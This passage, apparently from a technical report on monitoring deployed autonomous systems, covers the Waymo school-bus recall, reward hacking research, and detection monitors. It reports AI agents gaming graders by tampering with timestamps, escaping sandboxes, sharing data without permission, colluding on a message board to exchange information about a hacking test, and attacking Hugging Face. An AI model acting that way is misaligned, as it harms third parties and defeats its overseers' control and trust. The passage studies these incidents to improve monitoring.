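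The power of the test depends on the expected number of events, whatever those events are. A fleet that normally brakes hard 100 times per million miles can expect 10 such events in 100,000 miles. The larger fleet drives that far in about eight hours, so it would detect a doubling of hard braking in that time with the same reliability. To detect a doubling of a type of serious crash that happens once in 50 million miles, it would need 500 million miles, or nearly five years. This difference in waiting time is the main reason to watch leading signals such as hard braking, despite their faults.

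The figures in the table assume that crashes are independent and that the operator checks only one window. An operator who keeps checking needs a test designed for repeated checks. If a snowstorm or a badly marked junction causes several crashes at once, and the variance of the count is twice its mean, the probability of a false alarm at the 16-crash threshold rises from 5% to 11%.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

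One of the best-documented faults in a robotaxi fleet began with a software update, which Waymo described in its formal notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

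Waymo says the feature had been present earlier without causing this behaviour, so the fault came from a new component interacting with an old one. The sensors kept working normally. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images would probably not have raised an alarm, because stopped school buses are common.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then continued. Waymo's field monitoring identified the event, but the recall report doesn't give the date when staff recognised it as part of a pattern. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The agency had one incident on file at that point but judged it highly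 likely that there had been others.

The Atlanta case also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own recordings. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that film illegal passes. The bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police says the district discovered the violations only when staff reviewed the video. Staff found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

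The public therefore learned of the fault from news coverage, and the fullest public count came from a school district's cameras. Waymo noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing the increase. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule. The correction reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The last car received it 56 days after the first known event, and at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

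Counting citations might have raised an alarm sooner. Waymo links 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, or about 1.6 a week. Suppose it had previously received an average of one such citation every ten weeks. The chance of getting three or more in any given two weeks would then have been only about 0.1%, but at the new rate, three would arrive in about two weeks on average. An alarm set at three citations in two weeks could have gone off in early October, more than three weeks before the decision to send out the correction. But this assumes that Waymo received each citation immediately. Austin sends them by post, and it began looking for Waymo's cars only after the news from Atlanta.

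### Did the correction work?

On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers complained to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. They asked the company to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined. The five violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because all of them took place by 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, and the cars involved may still have had the old software. They do suggest that Waymo's assurance was premature.

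The later violations are harder to dismiss. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars, and a few more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, about five of them after the rollout ended. Excluding holidays, those five occurred over perhaps five and a half weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected about eight. If nothing had improved, there would still have been about a 17% chance of five or fewer. The count was too small to show whether the correction had reduced the rate, but it showed that the problem had not gone away.

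At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The car had stopped and sent the right query, so correcting its rules about blocking buses could not have prevented the violation.

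Some of the earlier violations may not fit Waymo's explanation either. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. The cars may also have had several weaknesses around school buses, and the recall may have dealt with the one the update had made worse. To find out, engineers would have to assign a cause to each violation and compare the rate for each cause before and after the correction.

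In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. Most incidents could fall after the correction even if the weekly rate had halved, because that period may be much longer than the nine weeks or so between the wide rollout of the faulty release and the end of the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the weekly rate before or after the correction.

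Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is about 22 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. By the 3/n rule, the citation rate would be below about 0.14 a week, less than a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025. This would be good evidence that the problem had shrunk a lot, if the statement is complete and schools and police were still looking for violations as carefully as before. It would also mean that the improvement came months after Waymo had declared the repair finished.

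Waymo believed that the November update made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of the little over 7,000 illegal passes that Austin's cameras record each year, but they also account for a small share of the traffic. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident.

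### What regulators require

US federal reporting concentrates on crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, they have had to report the more serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones in a monthly report. For example, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

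This rule doesn't require a company to report a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone, because there was no crash. In its December letter, NHTSA therefore asked for video of incidents that were "not reportable" under the order. The agency can demand such records once it has opened an investigation, and a company that fails to respond faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A company must also file a recall report once it decides that its software has a safety defect. Both duties apply only after somebody has noticed a problem.

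California has gone further in collecting leading signals. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated cars to report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year. The disengagement reports cover only testing, not commercial driving. In April 2025 the department proposed replacing them with reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in traffic. The proposal was still under revision at the end of 2025, so operators may want to check the current text with the department. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer, from July 2026, when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could alert the regulator to a pattern of violations before anyone is hurt, but only if police witness the violations or have recordings of them.

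Outside the United States, the main development is a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* says the framework covers monitoring after deployment as well as testing before approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the regulation as number 185. Governments have six months to object under the 1958 agreement behind such regulations, so it was adopted but not yet in force in November 2026.

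The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement, but it belongs to a separate agreement on global technical regulations, for which the same forum prepared a parallel text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that text also includes monitoring and reporting after deployment. US companies would have to follow it only if NHTSA made it a domestic rule. The European Union already requires manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

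How effective these monitoring duties are will depend on which events manufacturers have to count. If they only have to count crashes, their cars could illegally pass school buses for months and they would have nothing to report. A regulator could calculate a violation rate, and compare it before and after each software release, if manufacturers had to count traffic violations and the encounters where one could occur.

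## What if the reward stays high while the behaviour goes wrong?

An agent can earn more reward while doing its job worse if the reward formula leaves out something important or measures it badly. Researchers call this mismatch between the formula and what the designers want reward misspecification, and they call behaviour that exploits it reward hacking. The reward in the formula is the proxy reward, and the designers' aim is the true reward.

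### A car that never merges

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from simulated traffic. A learned policy controls a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road, among cars driven by simulated humans. The designers want short commutes, but the reward function rewards a high average speed across all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks avoided slowing it by stopping the car on the slip road and leaving it there.

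As an invented example, suppose 19 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has 3 km to travel. If the car merges, all 20 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds. If it stays where it is, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds. Staying put therefore raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, and the reward goes up by 14%. But once the stopped car has waited more than 500 seconds, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

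Pan and colleagues sort such mistakes into three types:

- Misweighting means that the formula contains the right things in the wrong proportions, for example with too small a penalty for harsh acceleration.
- An ontological mistake means that the formula measures something else that was supposed to stand for the same goal, such as average speed instead of commute time.
- A scope mistake means that the formula measures the right thing in too few places. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push the congestion on to local streets.

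### Why a reward monitor stays silent

A test for falling rewards can't detect the stopped car, because the reward has risen. The agent learned to stop during training, before anyone froze the policy. If engineers recorded the reference dataset after the agent had learned to stop, the reward won't have changed.

An operator could also look for rewards that are suspiciously high. In four of the nine formulas that Pan and colleagues tested, the proxy reward rose rapidly and the true reward dropped at a certain network size. So a sudden jump in reward after a software update is worth investigating, although it will often be a real improvement. But some reward hacking doesn't raise the proxy reward. When the team gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same while its true reward fell.

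Checking that the two rewards rise and fall together does not reliably prevent the problem. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes per policy and found that it was positive in most of their tasks, including some where the agent went on to hack the reward. A correlation describes only the situations that a particular policy gets into. An agent early in training rarely stops on the slip road for a whole episode, so its records may contain little evidence of what happens when it does.

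The most direct remedy is to measure the true aim, even if only occasionally. A city can't record every commute, but it could time a random sample of trips and compare the times with the reward. This would quickly reveal the stopped car, as long as the sample includes trips that never finish.

### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

Pan and colleagues used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, Covid restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxy reward and scored them on the true one. In their main experiment, they varied the number of parameters in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

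As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine formulas, abruptly for four of them. In the Covid task, the formula included public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues note that restrictions without a visible reason can cause unrest.

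Some flawed reward formulas did no harm. One version of the Atari task rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised their scores. In another version, the formula gave too little weight to smooth movement, and as training continued, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell.

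Whether behaviour has gone wrong can also depend on whose aims we judge it by. In the diabetes task, the larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance might prefer this treatment.

The abrupt changes are the most important result for monitoring because the trend across smaller networks does not predict them. An engineer who finds that a small network and a slightly larger one both merge safely may reasonably expect the next one to do the same, but it could stop on the slip road instead.

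### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Since the reward can't reveal these changes, Pan and colleagues proposed comparing the agent's actions with those of a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. Their test, called Polynomaly, works as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy for several episodes.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and work out how likely each policy is to choose each action there.
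3. Measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the differences into one score, using either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

One of their measures is the Hellinger distance. If the policies choose action *i* with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the distance is

½ × [(√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + …]

The distance between the trusted policy and the unknown policy is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they never choose the same action. In the Covid task, an agent can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. If the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, and the unknown policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the distance is about 0.33.

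One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The table shows how well two of the detectors ranked the remaining policies.

| Task and mistake in the formula | Problematic policies | AUROC, average distance | AUROC, range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
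| Merging, speed measured in too few places | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Motorway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Covid, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Neither detector worked well in every case, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The average distance did about as well as guessing when the formula rewarded speed instead of short commutes, the mistake that led to the stopped car. The range did better there and in the Covid task, perhaps because the policies disagreed sharply at a few moments and behaved alike otherwise.

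The numbers are also rough. The first task has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking a single pair differently would change the AUROC by almost 0.05.

A more basic limitation is that the distance measures how much the new policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. A new policy that drives better than the trusted one will also choose different actions. The comparison is therefore most useful for deciding which situations people should review before a release. If the new policy brakes where the old one merged, an engineer can replay that moment and judge which was right.

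### The same problem in language-model agents

More recent evidence comes from language-model agents, which are probably the most widely deployed agents trained by reinforcement learning in 2026. They work towards a goal by writing text and calling tools, for example to search the web, edit a file or run a program. An automatic grader often supplies the reward, so training reinforces anything that satisfies the grader.

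In an August 2026 report on an attack by its own agents, OpenAI describes reward hacking as a problem in all current leading language models. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a positive reward. Such tampering became more common over part of a training run.

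OpenAI also looked back at how often agents in training communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have shown no trend, so operators also need to record how serious each incident is.

OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find unexpected shortcuts. A monitor therefore has to check the agent's method against what the user has permitted, rather than flag every unusual one.

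Several signals are available while a language-model agent works or soon afterwards:

| Signal | What it contains | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A single command, search or file change, and its result | At each step |
| Action sequence | Everything the agent has done so far | Throughout the run |
| Written reasoning | Text in which the model works through the task before acting | Throughout the run, if the operator has access |
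| Task outcome | Whether the result passed a test or satisfied a grader | At the end |

The task outcome has the same weakness as any other reward, because a grader may pass work that the agent produced by cheating. The agent's written reasoning helped OpenAI find many of the cases above, but it is an imperfect signal.

Task difficulty is also useful context. The agents in OpenAI's report were taking a test of hacking skills with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange information about the test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. An operator could reasonably watch an agent more closely once it has been stuck for a long time.

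### Predicting failure from a partial run

If a monitor can predict early in a run that it will end badly, someone may be able to step in. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a monitor for groups of language-model agents that work together. After each step, the monitor reads the task and everything the agents have done so far, and gives a failure score between 0 and 1.

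The monitor is itself a small language model with a few extra trainable parts. Recorded runs with a verified outcome are slow to collect, so Zhang and colleagues make the existing ones harder to learn from. Training alternates between two steps, each using a batch of 32 partial runs:

1. In the "Dream" step, hold the monitor fixed and search for a small change to its internal weights that makes its predictions worse.
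2. In the "Discern" step, keep that change in place and train the monitor to predict the right outcomes anyway.

If Θ stands for the monitor's trainable parts, V for the change and L for its prediction error, the idea is roughly to find

min over Θ of [max over small V of L(Θ, V)]

The finished monitor runs without the change. Normal scores vary over a run, so each step has its own alarm threshold. To set the thresholds, the team ranked each score from a successful run against other successful runs at the same step, recorded the highest rank each run reached, and chose a cut-off that about 5% of those runs would exceed. BFAR also calibrates its alarm on the most extreme result in each healthy run. However, the calibration runs for this monitor came from its own training data, so the share of new successful runs that set off the alarm may not be 5%.

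The researchers tested the monitor on two collections of recorded runs. AFTraj-2K contains mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks, and a run counts as a failure if the agents didn't complete the task. StepShield contains safety incidents, where failure means an agent broke a rule. Only StepShield comes close to covering cases where the results are good but the behaviour is bad. In AFTraj-2K, a run that passed its test by cheating would count as a success, and a monitor trained on those labels would learn to classify such runs as successes.

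The next table compares Dream2Discern with five alternatives. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek are robot monitors from earlier sections, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to text. AgentForesight learns from runs in which someone has marked the decisive error, and TRACES tracks how signs of risk develop over a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a general-purpose model that judged the runs without special training. The methods in all but the last two rows use the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

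| Monitor | AFTraj-2K: runs classified correctly | AFTraj-2K: successes flagged when catching 95% of failures | StepShield: runs classified correctly | StepShield: successes flagged when catching 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Discern | 91% | 32% | 88% | 53% |
| TRACES | 87% | 66% | 71% | 80% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 87% | 89% | 70% | 81% |
| SAFE | 86% | 56% | 62% | 64% |
| AgentForesight | 77% | 90% | 79% | 78% |
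| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 100% | 87% | 39% |

Dream2Discern classified more runs correctly than SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and TRACES on both collections. Its lead was much larger on StepShield, where the test incidents followed patterns absent from the training data. But about half the runs in each collection are failures, which makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use. If only 1% of runs failed, a monitor that caught 95% of the failures and flagged 32% of the successes would be correct in about 3% of its alarms.

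The special training step may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same monitor without it, the monitor still classified 90% of AFTraj-2K runs and 88% of StepShield runs correctly. Much of the gap probably arises because Dream2Discern could adjust parts of its language model, while SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and TRACES used the output of a frozen one. Some of the researchers helped to create AFTraj-2K, AgentForesight and TRACES, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

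### How early are the warnings?

Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy and speed together with time-weighted accuracy:

½ × (average share of the run left at the alarm + share of successes with no alarm)

The first average covers only failed runs and counts a missed failure as zero. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 50%, because it misses every failure but raises no false alarms.

Dream2Discern scored 73% on AFTraj-2K. Together with its overall accuracy, this implies that failed runs had between 47% and 64% of their steps left on average when the alarm came. On StepShield it scored 56%, only slightly above a monitor that never raises an alarm, and the same calculation gives between 11% and 36% of steps left. TRACES scored 49%, slightly below such a monitor. The score doesn't show whether the late alarms on StepShield came just before the agents broke a rule or some time afterwards.

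In one coding run, an agent assigned to test a program replaced a correct median function with one that returned the maximum. Dream2Discern predicted failure at that step, two steps before the test failed. The version without the special training raised an alarm only after the test had failed. The team chose this run to illustrate a useful warning, so it can't show how often this happens.

Failure also can't be predicted reliably too early in a run. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed one action in recorded runs and let a model continue from there. Of the verified continuations that began from failed runs, 86% succeeded. Some of the improvement may have come from the model that took over, but the result suggests that many failures aren't inevitable early on. A monitor that predicts failure too soon will sometimes flag a run that would have recovered by itself.

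### From single actions to whole runs

Many safeguards check one action at a time. They block forbidden commands and ask the user before running sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains that this isn't enough for a model that works alone for hours or days, because each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

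OpenAI found this out during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

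OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is working around a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. In one, the model tried to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason.

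This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay. It says it deliberately made the first version cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a practical problem. The replayed situations also came from the failures that prompted the new safeguards, which makes them an easier test than unfamiliar problems.

### How long did OpenAI take to notice?

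Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking OpenAI's test of hacking skills at the time and had got out of their isolated environment. In its account of the incident, OpenAI gives the dates on which staff noticed, or could have noticed, that something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
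|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they let it continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 6 before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | 5 after |
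| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 9 after |

The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI, not the attack itself. OpenAI linked the two the next day, when it found stolen credentials during its own investigation and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials.

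The number of agents involved also made the events hard to follow. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of the most important evidence was in the combined records. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

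Another case took longer to discover. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, in June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

The nine days in the Hugging Face case are a detection delay, but the earlier alerts could have given two weeks of lead time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June, its monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff correctly traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Whether that was a poor decision at the time depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

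## What can be done once the alarm sounds?

An alarm prevents harm only if there is a safe response that the car can complete within the lead time, given its current position and speed. Braking can't prevent a collision if the car is already too close to stop, and a lane change doesn't help if a lorry occupies the next lane. Engineers therefore have to design the response together with the monitor. The table compares four common responses. A minimal-risk stop brings the car to rest where it endangers people least.

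| Response | What it needs | Time it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler controller | Working sensors, and a controller known to be safe from the current state | A fraction of a second to switch | The switch comes too late |
| Replanning | An accurate picture of the scene, and a safe path to find | Under a second to several seconds | No safe path exists, or the check misses an obstacle |
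| Minimal-risk stop | Working brakes, and steering if the car has to leave its lane | About 2 seconds from 50 km/h, longer to reach a safe place | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Handover to a human | An alert person who understands the situation | Often 5 to 15 seconds | The person reacts late or wrongly |

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented it in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while it runs. The learned policy controls the system until its next action would leave the simple controller unable to take over safely. The simple controller then takes over before that action is carried out.

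Suppose the simple controller can only brake, at 7 m/s², and switching to it takes 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 13.8 metres while braking, so it has to switch at least 18 metres from a stationary obstacle. If worn brakes slow it at only 5 m/s², a car that switches at 18 metres hits the obstacle at 27 km/h. The fallback can deteriorate along with the agent, so engineers should set the switching point from recent measurements of the brakes.

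A late decision can also be a reason to switch. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, consider a learned driver that usually responds quickly but occasionally takes much longer. If no observation arrives within a time limit, a rule-based controller takes over and keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from others. A long limit leaves the car acting on outdated information about the road, while a short one switches away from the smoother learned driver too often. At ten decisions per second, if 1 decision in 1,000 exceeded the limit, the car would switch about every 100 seconds. Su and colleagues use a mathematical model of the switch to choose the limit that maximises efficiency while meeting a safety requirement.

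### How long does a person need?

Takeover time is the time from the car's request that the driver take control to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds for 520 such cases, with an average of 2.72 seconds. An average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

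Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Holding a device or looking at something other than the road made them take over later. Age had no consistent effect.

A few drivers take much longer than average to take over. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 5% of drivers would then need more than 5.6 seconds, and nearly 2% would need more than 7.

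Drivers also need time to recover after they touch the controls. The studies that Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead, which leaves an average of 6 seconds after the driver takes over. But a driver who sees no danger may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. The best warning time also depends on the goal. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

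Most of the driving monitors described earlier give an average warning of around a second in traffic, which is too little time for a person to take over. Two cars gave even less in the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, requesting a takeover on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. A person is a reasonable fallback for roadworks that the car knows about a kilometre ahead, but a sudden hazard needs an automatic response.

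### Why stopping can be dangerous

A stationary car is an obstacle for everyone behind it. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane and the next driver approaches at 100 km/h, needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs about 97 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 60 metres away, the driver hits it at about 82 km/h.

Pulling over first reduces this risk, but the car then has to steer, check the next lane and find a free space, possibly with the same faulty sensors that caused the alarm. A car that stops in a junction or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on slowly. The best place to stop therefore changes throughout a trip, so the car should choose one before any alarm and keep updating that choice as it drives.

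### Checking and replacing a plan

*AutoAgent0*, the system of plan checks introduced earlier, can do more than stop. It works around a frozen driving policy in five steps:

1. Build a picture of the scene with a separate detector.
2. Score each path that the policy proposes, and reject those that fall below a threshold or break fixed rules.
3. If no path passes, ask a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to choose from 15 types of manoeuvre. They include waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle in the next lane.
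4. Generate versions of that manoeuvre with different speeds and sideways distances, and check them in the same way.
5. If all of them fail, tell the model why and let it choose again, up to a limit. If nothing passes, brake.

The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, the benchmark of paired familiar and unfamiliar routes. On unfamiliar routes, the system raised the success rate of the driving policy SparseDriveV2 from 52.7% to 81.0%, UniAD's from 27.6% to 69.0% and BridgeDrive's from 75.0% to 85.3%.

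Some of the gain probably came from better sensors. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 normally use only cameras, while *AutoAgent0* added a detector that also uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. BridgeDrive already used lidar and was the basis for that detector, so its smaller gain better shows how much checking and replanning add.

The next table shows what happened as the researchers added each part to SparseDriveV2. The figures average familiar and unfamiliar routes.

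| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With plan checks, and braking if no plan passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Plan checks alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that only brakes may never reach its destination. Adding recovery manoeuvres got many of the stopped cars moving again but nearly tripled the collisions. Over 1,000 routes, the manoeuvres would add about 94 successes and 95 collisions. The full system is still much safer than the policy alone, but an operator who cares most about avoiding collisions might prefer the version that only brakes.

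Even with the full system, the car sometimes avoided a collision but stopped permanently. This happened most often where the car had to steer around an obstacle and no manoeuvre fitted the narrow space. The researchers don't say how many times it happened.

The team also tested six alternatives to *AutoAgent0* with SparseDriveV2, running each on 160 routes. All six lowered the success rate, from 63.8% to between 46.3% and 61.3%, while *AutoAgent0* raised it to 83.8%. With one alternative, the car braked for an obstacle, never found a way past it and ran out of time. The team adapted these methods itself, so their inventors might have got better results.

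Two of the failures show how a car can crash despite a warning. In one, a monitor correctly requested braking as animals crossed the road, but the software that compared plans ranked the policy's original path higher, and the car hit the animals. In the other, a monitor needed three consecutive warnings before it would slow the car. There were fewer than three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

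### What if the world doesn't wait?

The simulator pauses whenever *AutoAgent0* asks the vision-language model for a manoeuvre. In a separate timing test, Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main experiments, took a median of 4.69 seconds to answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that the system would protect a car during such a delay on a real road.

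The plan checks are much faster, at about 0.08 seconds for a typical batch. A real car could therefore reject a dangerous plan, start braking at once and request a manoeuvre while it slows down. From 50 km/h, it would stop before the answer arrived. This could work for a blocked lane but not for a hazard that the car can only avoid by swerving immediately. The car would also have to check the answer against the current scene, because other vehicles would have moved.

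### A recovery routine that the driver never practised

A policy may perform badly with a fallback it was not trained with. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They added a recovery routine that takes over after a collision, when the car leaves the road, or when it has been almost stationary for more than 50 steps. The routine tries short forward or reverse movements until the car exceeds 5 km/h or 30 steps have passed.

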